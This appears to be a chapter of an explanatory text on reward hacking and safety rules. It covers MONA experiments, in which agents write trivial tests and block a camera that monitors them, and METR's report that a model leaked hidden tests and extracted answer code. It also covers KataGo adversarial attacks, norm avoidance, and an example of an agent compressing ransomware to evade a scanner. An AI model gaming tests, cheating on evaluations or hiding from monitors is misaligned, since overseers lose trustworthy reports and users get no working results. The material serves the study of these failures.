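In the programming task, where the agent writes its own tests and then code to pass them, the agent is Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model. Another copy of the model rates whether the ten tests for each problem are valid and correct, but its instructions do not mention whether they cover all the cases. This rating counts a tenth as much as the share of tests that the code passes. Some invented figures show how that leads to a hack:

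| Tests that the agent writes | Rating, after weighting | Share of tests passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| careful | 0.09 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| trivial | 0.08 | 1.00 | 1.08 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the trivial tests because they lead to a higher total reward. MONA favours the careful tests because it trains the first step only on that step's reward, which is 0.09 for careful tests and 0.08 for trivial ones. Farquhar and colleagues gave both methods the same rewards, so the methods differed only in whether later rewards influenced earlier steps.

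The experiment used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation, and trained ten agents with each method. After about 500 training steps, an agent from each method attempted a problem that required code to sort a list. The agent from ordinary training wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, so its code passed every test by returning the list unchanged. The MONA agent wrote code that sorted the list. The ordinary agents earned more measured reward this way but did worse on the held-out tests.

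Gemini could already write good code, so the researchers told it to act as a "bad programmer" to leave room for improvement. They acknowledge that this probably affected what the agents learned. Without the instruction, ordinary training still leads to the hack, while the model learns nothing new with MONA, whose only benefit is then that training does not make a good programmer worse.

In an interview with David Lindner, one of MONA's developers, Filan (2025) objected that a rater that checks only correctness should rate a trivial test as highly as a careful one, since both can be correct. Lindner replied that MONA would then at least not push the agent towards trivial tests. He also thinks the rating model rated more comprehensive tests slightly higher, although nobody had instructed it to. The researchers did not try a rater without this tendency. Lindner considers the tendency realistic,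 because a person would find ten copies of the same test odd.

That seems reasonable, but it makes the result depend on the rater. Careful tests are harder to write and may contain more mistakes. If a strict rater gave careful tests 0.08 and trivial ones 0.09, MONA would train the agent to write trivial tests.

Some agents also used a single-step hack, writing code that listed the expected answer to each test. The researchers penalized long code to discourage this. But the penalty probably strengthened the incentive to use the multi-step hack, because code that returns a list unchanged is shorter than code that sorts it.

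### Blocking the camera

Farquhar and colleagues used a game called Camera Dropbox to study longer plans. The agent moves around a 4 × 4 grid and can push two boxes into a hole in the corner, but the designer wants only one box in the hole. A camera monitors the hole and ends the game when it detects a box going in. The agent gets 1 point per box and loses 0.01 per step, so it can earn more by first blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both boxes into the hole.

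If the intended plan takes 6 steps and the exploit takes 15, their game scores are 0.94 and 1.85. The designer's true measure has the same step penalty, but it adds 1 point for the first box and subtracts 1 for the second, so the exploit scores −0.15 on it.

The researchers calculated forecasts from a policy that plays the game as intended, and added random noise to imitate a less reliable overseer. They also varied the *optimisation horizon*, which is the number of steps whose rewards the agent takes into account. A horizon of one step is MONA, and a horizon as long as the game is ordinary reinforcement learning. The results depended on both:

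- With accurate forecasts and a horizon of one step, the agent did not learn the exploit. Longer horizons made the exploit more likely.
- With noisier forecasts, the one-step agent followed the intended plan less reliably and needed a longer horizon to do well. Even with a lot of noise, some horizon gave good performance without any exploits.
- With no forecasts, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task at all. But it avoided the exploit better than an agent with very noisy forecasts, so a bad overseer can be worse than none.

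In another version, the agent needed one, two or three boxes to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the longer its planning horizon could be before the exploit appeared. A designer who does not know what the exploit is cannot calculate this limit and has to guess cautiously.

A longer horizon usually raises the score, but not always. In a three-step example from Farquhar and colleagues, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 points and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91. The second agent takes a path that is better over two steps but leads to a large loss on the third.

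MONA may also work partly by keeping the agent from trying the exploit. To check whether it does more, the researchers took a neural network that always blocked the camera and trained it with MONA. The network unlearned the exploit and learned the intended plan in about as many steps as a new agent needs. They show the best of three runs and report that the others were similar.

### What the agent can no longer discover

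How much performance MONA gives up depends on how far the overseer can see. Farquhar and colleagues prove two results about this:

- If the forecasts equal the values of the best policy, MONA finds a best policy, so the restriction costs nothing.
- If the forecasts equal the values of an expert's policy, the agent does at least as well as the expert. At every step, it picks the action that would be best if the expert took over afterwards.

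The second result allows an agent to surpass its overseer, but an agent trained on final results can go further because it can learn from consequences the overseer would not foresee. Farquhar and colleagues think a MONA agent would have had great difficulty learning AlphaGo's Move 37, if it could have learned it at all, because people did not foresee how useful the move would be. They add that the move was good because the reward in Go is exactly specified. When the reward may be wrong, they do not assume that people can tell whether an incomprehensible plan with a high score is brilliant or an exploit.

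Filan, who follows computer Go closely, doubts that Move 37 is the best example. Lee and the commentators took the move seriously once they saw it, so Filan thinks a top professional might have rated it highly, although a strong amateur would not. He thinks some of the openings that Go programs introduced are more convincing examples. People understood these only after working through about ten further moves.

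Lindner accepts that MONA would miss some exceptional moves. But he expects MONA agents could still become significantly superhuman, because people are much better at judging a good idea than at having one. He gives the example of research proposals, where he often recognises an excellent idea that he would not have had himself.

Filan proposed an experiment that could measure, in Elo points, how much weaker a restricted Go program would be than an unrestricted one. A researcher would train a program with forecasts from another that plays like a good amateur, then measure how far the new program surpassed the amateur-level one. The experiments by Farquhar and colleagues cannot provide that figure because in all of them the score was a poor measure of what the designer wanted.

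The designer can reduce the loss by letting the agent take longer steps. Lindner recommends the longest step that is still too short for the agent to cause catastrophic harm or set up a plan that people cannot undo. For example, an overseer might judge an hour of work on a research task instead of waiting a day for the final result. Quantilizers offer a similar choice between safety and performance, and Lindner thinks neither method is clearly better without a direct comparison.

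### Forecasts that can be fooled

The overseer's forecasts can be too narrow or too close to the actual results. The safest overseer approves a step only if it would help the overseer finish the task personally, but then the agent cannot learn any plan the overseer could not carry out. Farquhar and colleagues expect that it will often be better to judge how useful the step is if the agent continues. But if the overseer let the agent finish and used the actual reward as the forecast, the method would be ordinary reinforcement learning. In a loan-decision task, hacking returned when the researchers based the forecasts on how a fixed copy of the model completed the task.

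A more accurate forecast is not always safer. Filan considers an agent that sets up a company whose profits will come from something dishonest:

- An overseer who does not foresee the profits has no reason to approve.
- An overseer who foresees both the profits and the dishonesty rejects the plan.
- An overseer who foresees only the profits approves, and training then rewards the dishonest plan.

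Lindner thinks the last case is unlikely when a person imagines how the plan would unfold, but agrees that it could happen with a prediction market, in which people bet on the result. Some traders might notice that a plan will earn a high reward by cheating and bet accordingly, without telling the overseer about the cheating.

There is little independent evidence so far. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, examined the results the original researchers had released for neural networks, then tested an overseer that learns from examples. This overseer has two classifiers, one estimating the chance of intended behaviour and the other the chance of an exploit. The reward is the difference between the two estimates.

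| Training | Games with the exploit | Games with the intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, accurate forecasts | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, learned forecasts (Heath's best run) | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The figures for ordinary training and accurate forecasts come from the released files. They confirm the published contrast but don't show that new training runs would reproduce it.

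With learned forecasts, the agent neither behaved as intended nor used the exploit in about 88% of games. Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack, so the absence of exploits is little evidence of whether the learned overseer is safe. The low success rate is also hard to interpret because Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and mostly ran each setting only once. Longer training could lead to the intended behaviour or bring back the exploit.

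Lindner himself criticises the original test environments as unrealistic. Nobody would build a coding agent the way it is done in the programming task, and he would most like to see MONA tested where people are trying to build the best agent they can.

### How much performance depends on cheating

When a model cheats in an evaluation, a rule against cheating can appear to reduce its performance severely. METR (2026), a nonprofit research group, found an example in June when it tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. The test included over 100 tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

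METR summarises the results as a *50% time horizon*. This is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that it is not how long the model can keep working.

METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model that it had tested with the same software, and the estimate depended heavily on how it counted these attempts:

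| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| counts as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| METR discards the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| counts as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR does not consider any of these estimates a robust measure of the model's abilities. The highest is far above the range in which METR thinks its tasks are reliable, and discarding the attempts left no data for several informative long tasks.

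The 270-hour figure counts answers the model got by cheating as finished work, so the 96% drop to 11.3 hours overstates how much useful performance is lost under a rule against cheating. A user who needs working software gains nothing when the model finds the answer key, just as Pac-Man's designer gains nothing from ghost points after deciding that ghosts are off limits.

The lower figure does not measure performance under the rule either. METR applied the rule when it scored the attempts, after the model had already cheated. The model might have been able to solve the tasks it failed for cheating if it had tried them honestly.

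Suppose a model solves 30 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 40 and fails the other 30. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% if the evaluator discards those attempts. Now suppose a rule closes the loopholes, and the model honestly solves 10 of the 40 tasks it used to cheat on. The score that counted cheating as success falls from 70% to 40%, but the number of tasks the model solves honestly rises from 30 to 40. Nobody could have predicted the 40% from any of the three original success rates.

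To measure the real effect, METR would have to repeat the tasks with the loopholes closed. METR also believes that the instructions and task wording can influence how often a model cheats, so the result might not hold for other instructions. It relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend to reach its overall conclusion that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly better than the best existing models at software and research tasks. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says this did not change its conclusions.

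METR found it reassuring that the cheating was so overt, because more dangerous tendencies would then probably be noticed too. It would worry more if future models seemed to misbehave much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. Farquhar and colleagues describe how ordinary training could teach an agent to do this. In their example, an agent learns to make money by sending ransomware, and a scanner detects the malicious code. If the designer then penalises the agent whenever the scanner raises an alarm, the agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. They argue that a MONA agent would not learn to do this, because compressing the code would not make the step look more useful to the overseer.

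## How opponents and agents adapt to a fixed rule

An agent can adapt to a fixed rule, for example by compressing malicious code to get it past a scanner. Opponents can adapt too, but most tests of safety rules miss this because they use opponents that never change. One exception is a test of the Go program KataGo. Researchers gave the program a rule, measured how much strength it lost, and then let an opponent train against the restricted version.

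### An opponent that wins by passing

KataGo learns by playing against itself, as AlphaZero does. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) attacked it in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, when it was the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained a second program, the adversary, on games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could use KataGo's network to predict its replies, but otherwise played like any other opponent.

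A game of Go ends when both players pass in a row. Human players then agree which stones are dead and remove them before counting. KataGo was playing under computer rules, which leave most dead stones on the board and count an empty area that touches both colours for neither player. The adversary secured one corner and left a few dead stones in KataGo's much larger territory. KataGo passed without capturing them, the adversary passed as well, and the adversary won on the count.

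This worked in 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, which plays at about the level of a weak professional. Training the adversary took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary was otherwise a poor player and lost to human amateurs.

Some people suspected that KataGo passed because it expected the human way of counting. Wang and colleagues reject this explanation because they had switched off the features that make KataGo play more like a human, and because its training had included the computer rules.

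### The passing rule and its price

The researchers then restricted when KataGo could pass. Their rule relies on *pass-alive* groups, the unconditionally safe groups that Benson's algorithm finds. A region is pass-alive territory if only such groups border it and every point in it, with at most one exception, is next to one of them. The opponent then has no room to build a living group inside. The rule has two parts:

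- KataGo may pass only if it has no legal moves, or if all its legal moves are inside its own pass-alive territory.
- KataGo may not play inside that territory. Without this part, a program that could not pass might fill in its own territory until the opponent could capture it.

Under this rule, games usually continue until the whole board is settled, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. The computer then removes the hopeless stones before counting, so the trick no longer works. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against the restricted program.

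To measure the price, Wang and colleagues played the restricted program against the unrestricted one:

| Search per move | Wins by the restricted program | Elo difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 456 of 1,000 | −31 | −52 to −9 |
| 2,048 visits | 461 of 1,000 | −27 | −49 to −6 |

A visit is one step of the search and usually adds one position. Wang and colleagues describe the two programs as about equally strong, but both differences are statistically significant. If the programs were equal and the games independent, a result at least this lopsided would occur in about 0.6% of such matches without search and 1.5% with it.

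Even so, without search, the rule lowers the win rate against an equal opponent by only 4.4 percentage points and raises the win rate against the passing adversary from 0.1% to 100%. It therefore improves the overall win rate if more than about 4% of opponents use the passing trick.

KataGo finished its search before the programmers removed the option to pass, so the search still included passing as an option on later turns. KataGo had also not trained with the rule. A program that planned around the rule might lose less, as the Pac-Man agent did when it trained with the ban on eating ghosts.

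Part of the loss may come from *seki*, in which two opposing groups share empty points and whoever plays there first loses stones. The rule can force KataGo to play on one of these points. In one example from Wang and colleagues, the unrestricted program passes and wins by 8.5 points, while the restricted program has to play in the seki and loses by 25.5.

Another adversary learned to exploit this. It consistently set up seki positions and beat the restricted program, although it lost to the unrestricted one. The loss of about 30 Elo points therefore applies to play against one opponent that did not exploit the rule's weaknesses, and the loss can be far larger against one that does.

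### What the next adversary found

Wang and colleagues also trained a new adversary from scratch against the restricted program. It found a different attack, which they call *cyclic*. The adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning usually stays above 99% for most of the game, and often drops only one move before the capture.

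The cyclic adversary won all 1,048 games against the restricted program when the program played without search. It also won 95.7% of 1,052 games when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. The passing trick had worked only against programs with little or no search.

The program had this weakness even without the rule. The same adversary won 97.3% of games against the unrestricted program at 4,096 visits, and 72% of 50 games at ten million. The passing rule blocked one way of beating the program but not this one, which already existed and which nobody had noticed.

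The defence did make a successful attack harder to develop. Training the cyclic adversary took about 109 times as much computing power as training the passing adversary. The defence accounts for only part of that increase, because much of the extra computing power went into practising against versions of KataGo that search. A version of the adversary with a third of the training won 65% of games at 4,096 visits.

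People can use the attack too. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned it from the game records and, without a computer's help, beat a top-ranked KataGo program in more than 90% of games on a public server.

### Later defences

A programmer can write a rule about passing in a few lines because passing is a single, recognisable move. The cyclic attack takes many ordinary moves, so a rule against it would have to describe the dangerous positions. KataGo's developers instead added such positions to its training in December 2022, starting 0.08% of its practice games from them.

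This worked well against the original adversary. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that a network from May 2023 beat it in 94.1% of 2,000 games, even without search. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the improved networks, it won 47% of games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three stronger defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first was KataGo's own continued training on cyclic positions. For the second, they alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the improved KataGo. For the third, they built a new Go program with a *vision transformer*, a different kind of neural network, in case the usual kind was causing the weakness.

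New adversaries beat all three. The table includes figures from Wang and colleagues and from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research institute FAR.AI:

| Defence | Visits per move | Wins by a newly trained adversary |
|---|---|---|
| passing rule only | 4,096 | 95.7% |
| training on cyclic positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| training on cyclic positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| training on cyclic positions, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
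| training on cyclic positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The win rates depend on how long each adversary trained, so they do not rank the defences reliably. But each defence failed against an opponent that could adapt to it. The newest network Tseng and colleagues tested is from May 2024, so their results do not show whether later versions of KataGo are still vulnerable.

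The defences also had some success. After nine rounds, the program could beat all the earlier adversaries. A new adversary won 81% of games against it at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against an attack that stays the same takes little computing power, and suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. In their experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them.

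### Agents that create their own exceptions

KataGo's opponents exploited a rule that bound KataGo. An agent can also exploit a rule that binds itself, especially if the rule has exceptions.

In the doctoral thesis *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) uses the term *norm avoidance* for cases where an agent obeys the wording of a rule but defeats its purpose, for example by deliberately bringing about an exception. Alcaraz compares this to people who adopted dogs during the COVID-19 lockdowns partly so that they would be allowed outside.

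In one example, Pac-Man is forbidden to eat ghosts, except that he may eat an orange ghost next to him to protect himself. Since eating a ghost still earns points, he gains by seeking out orange ghosts so that the exception lets him eat them.

A rough calculation shows how strong this incentive can be. In Neufeld's small maze, a ghost is worth 200 points, each step costs 1 point, and losing instead of winning costs 1,000. Suppose that it takes ten steps to reach the orange ghost and that Pac-Man has a probability p of being caught on the way. The expected gain from the detour is

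200(1 − p) − 10 − 1,000p = 190 − 1,200p

This is positive whenever p is below about 16%. An exception meant for emergencies would then make it profitable to walk into danger.

Alcaraz presents the orange ghost as an example of a bad incentive, not as the measured behaviour of a trained agent. The thesis does report norm avoidance in tests of another system Alcaraz had built.

Adding an exception to a rule can raise the best achievable score but never lower it. The extra points may come from the behaviour the rule was meant to prevent, so an exception can look harmless to a designer who checks only the score.

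Alcaraz's solution is to ask who caused the exception. The agent estimates how likely each action is to bring an exception about. It counts as responsible if it chose an action that made the exception more likely than another available action would have. In the simplest version, the agent chooses by strict priority:

1. Commit as few violations as possible.
2. Make as little use as possible of exceptions for which the agent is responsible.
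3. Earn as much reward as possible.

If an automatic tram may exceed the speed limit only when it is late, a tram that maximises reward will wait at the stop to collect more passengers, become late, and then speed. Under Alcaraz's method, the tram leaves on time, which closes this loophole but means it carries fewer passengers.

Alcaraz tested the method on six small problems like this one. An agent that only maximised reward behaved correctly in one, and the simplest version of the method in four. A version that also looked for routes to the goal that involved no exception succeeded in five. The last version solved all six because it also excused exceptions that arose while the agent was pursuing another legitimate goal.

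These problems are too simple to show how well the method would work in a real game. Alcaraz designed them to cover the cases in the definition of norm avoidance, and they involve no chance. The more elaborate versions of the method also need the designer to list the agent's legitimate goals. If that list is too broad, the agent can use one of the goals to justify avoiding a norm. Strict priority can also cause problems in larger games, where small errors in the estimates made Neufeld's Pac-Man stand still.

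### The nearest unblocked strategy

A rule without exceptions can still leave room for something almost identical to what it forbids. Yudkowsky calls this the problem of the *nearest unblocked strategy*. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An optimising agent finds that a harmful plan earns the highest score.
2. The designer notices and forbids that plan.
3. Plans that closely resemble it tend to earn almost as much, for the same reasons.
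4. The best plan still allowed is therefore likely to be a close relative of the forbidden one, and likely to do similar harm.
5. If the designer forbids that plan too, the agent moves on to the next, until it reaches one that the designer fails to notice.

Step 4 does not follow from optimisation alone. When a rule forbids the best option, an optimiser takes the next best, which is the one most similar to the forbidden option only if similar plans have similar scores. In chess, moving a piece one square further can turn a winning move into a blunder, so the second-best move may have nothing in common with the best.

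KataGo's opponents provide evidence on both sides, although here the opponent was the optimiser, not the agent bound by the rule. When the passing rule blocked the first attack, the next adversary found one unrelated to passing. Most of the attacks that beat later defences, however, were new versions of the cyclic attack, with a ring of a different size or different stones inside it. Many of these adversaries had started from an older cyclic adversary, which made a similar attack more likely, but one started from a version that had not yet learned the cyclic attack and still developed a cyclic attack.

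One exception was another adversary, which got KataGo to give away two stones as if it could then take one back. The rule against repeating a position prevented the recapture. This "gift attack" won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits.

### When forbidding a plan is enough

How well a ban works depends partly on how many harmful alternatives remain. In Pac-Man, a ban on eating ghosts works because nothing else in the maze earns points in a similar way. The text adventures offer many more options. Mujtaba and colleagues found that agents that were steered away from violence in these games tended to deceive and spy more.

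Suppose n harmful plans score higher than the best harmless one, and the designer's rules have an independent 90% chance of covering each. The chance that the rules cover all of them is 0.9ⁿ, which is 73% for three plans, 12% for 20, and about 0.003% for 100. If the rules miss even one, the agent will choose a harmful plan. In practice these chances are not independent, because one well-written rule may cover a hundred variations at once.

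A rule is more likely to cover variations of a behavior if it forbids the outcome rather than a specific act. In the game Camera Dropbox, an agent blocks a camera so that it can push a second box into a hole. If the designer forbids putting a box in front of the camera, the agent might find another way to block the view. A limit of one box in the hole covers every such method, including those the designer has not thought of.

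But the designer has to be able to detect the outcome. If the camera provides the only evidence of a second box, the limit gives the agent a reason to block the camera. By contrast, a program can easily check whether KataGo has broken the passing rule by passing too early, but the rule does not address losing to a weak player, which is the outcome that matters.

### Does it help if the agent values the rule?

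The most an agent can gain by evading a rule is the amount the rule lowers its best possible score. If a ban on eating ghosts lowers that score by 800 points, evading the ban gains the agent at most 800 points. If one of the highest-scoring policies already obeys the rule, an agent that only maximizes its score gains nothing by evading it. Designers can therefore estimate the incentive to evade a rule from how much the rule lowers the best possible score.

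A common reply to Yudkowsky's argument is to put the rule inside the objective, so that the agent has a reason to obey it. Suppose a filter stops an agent from eating ghosts, which are worth 200 points each. An agent that could switch off the filter would gain 200 points for each ghost it then ate. If the objective also subtracted 1,000 points per ghost, the agent would instead lose 800 points for each one.

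This difference matters mainly for agents that can affect the computers they run on, since no legal move in Pac-Man or chess can switch off a filter. But even in a game, an agent that has only trained with a filter may depend on it, as the Snake agent did.

Putting the rule inside the objective protects the filter but doesn't correct a badly written rule, because the agent optimizes for the rule as written. A Pac-Man agent that loses points for every forbidden ghost it eats can still gain points by eating orange ghosts if the rule allows this in self-protection.

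### Following the spirit of a restriction

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong looked for a way to make agents follow the spirit of a restriction. In a blog post, *Restrictions that are hard to hack*, he imagines a parent who sends a child to play quietly and says, "I'll be checking up on you!" The child knows the parent will check only at midnight. The child can either play quietly the whole time or make noise until 23:59, stay silent for two minutes, and start making noise again.

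Armstrong noticed that the second child's behaviour gives away the restriction, because anyone listening could tell that something unusual happens around midnight. If the check could come at any minute of an eight-hour night, the two silent minutes narrow its timing from 480 possibilities to 2, which is about 8 bits of information. A child who is quiet all night reveals nothing about when the check will come. The sudden silence would also be pointless if the parent stopped checking, whereas playing quietly would still make sense.

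He turns this into a test for an AI that designs a second AI and gives it a goal. The second AI follows the spirit of a restriction if it meets three conditions:

- It does not break the restriction.
- Its goal, the information it receives and how well it expects to do would be much the same if the restriction were absent or slightly different.
- An observer who knew its design, goal and information would find it very hard to work out what the restriction was.

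The second condition requires that the restriction leave the agent almost as able to achieve its own goal as before. This excludes every rule that substantially reduces that ability, unless the designer also changes the goal. It also excludes some adaptation that designers want, such as learning during training to plan around a ban.

Armstrong himself added a note that the method does not seem to work as stated. His example is a requirement that all paperclips contain gold. An AI could either aim for paperclips of a certain commercial value, which would lead it to use gold, or leave the iron impure, so that each paperclip contains a few gold atoms. Both approaches seem to pass the test, but they produce very different paperclips. He had also warned that even a working version would depend on a well-chosen restriction.

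One reader of the post compared the noisy child to a program that has fitted its training data too closely. The reader suggested that the agent should obey many slightly different restrictions, such as checks at 23:58 and 23:59, so that the child would have to be quiet all night. Tseng and colleagues' proposal to train KataGo against a large collection of attacks is similar. But in both cases somebody has to decide which variations to include, and they may leave out a gift attack.

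### Moral rules and safe behaviour

Perhaps an agent could avoid these problems by following moral rules, which people have developed to cover a wide range of situations. *Deontology*, the family of moral theories based on duties and prohibitions, looks especially suitable because many versions prohibit harming others. Logicians have also formalized reasoning about duties in ways a program can use.

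D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, argues that an agent bound by moral rules need not be safe. He calls an AI safe if it does not unduly harm or endanger people, and he focuses on extreme harms such as human extinction. By his definition, a morally aligned AI must have moral rules that apply to almost any action and largely guide what it does. These rules need only plausibly count as moral, so they may come from a popular but false theory.

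Safety and morality don't always go together in an AI. D'Alessandro's example of a safe but immoral AI is an abusive chatbot that can talk only to a few researchers, who know to ignore its insults. For a moral but unsafe AI, he imagines one that follows a theory of maximising total benefit and sacrifices many human test subjects. That theory is not deontological, but he argues that standard versions of deontology carry risks of their own.

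D'Alessandro argues that people would seldom be able to know that the harm an AI causes is justified, even if following the correct moral rules guaranteed that it was. They would have to be confident that the rules are correct, that training instilled them reliably, that the AI applies them correctly, and that its approximations are good when it cannot apply them directly. If each of these has an independent 90% chance of being true, the chance that all four are is only 66%.

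For this reason, among others, he would put safety first when the risk of catastrophe is large enough. Unlike extinction, a safety measure can usually be reversed. He also thinks people may have good reasons to protect humanity even against an AI that seems morally exemplary.

D'Alessandro argues that following moral rules does not automatically make an agent safe. He doesn't estimate how often moral rules and safety would conflict, nor does he claim that the rules are useless or always lead to danger. If he is right, a designer who wants to prevent a particular catastrophe should add an explicit rule against it, rather than rely on the agent to derive one from its moral rules.
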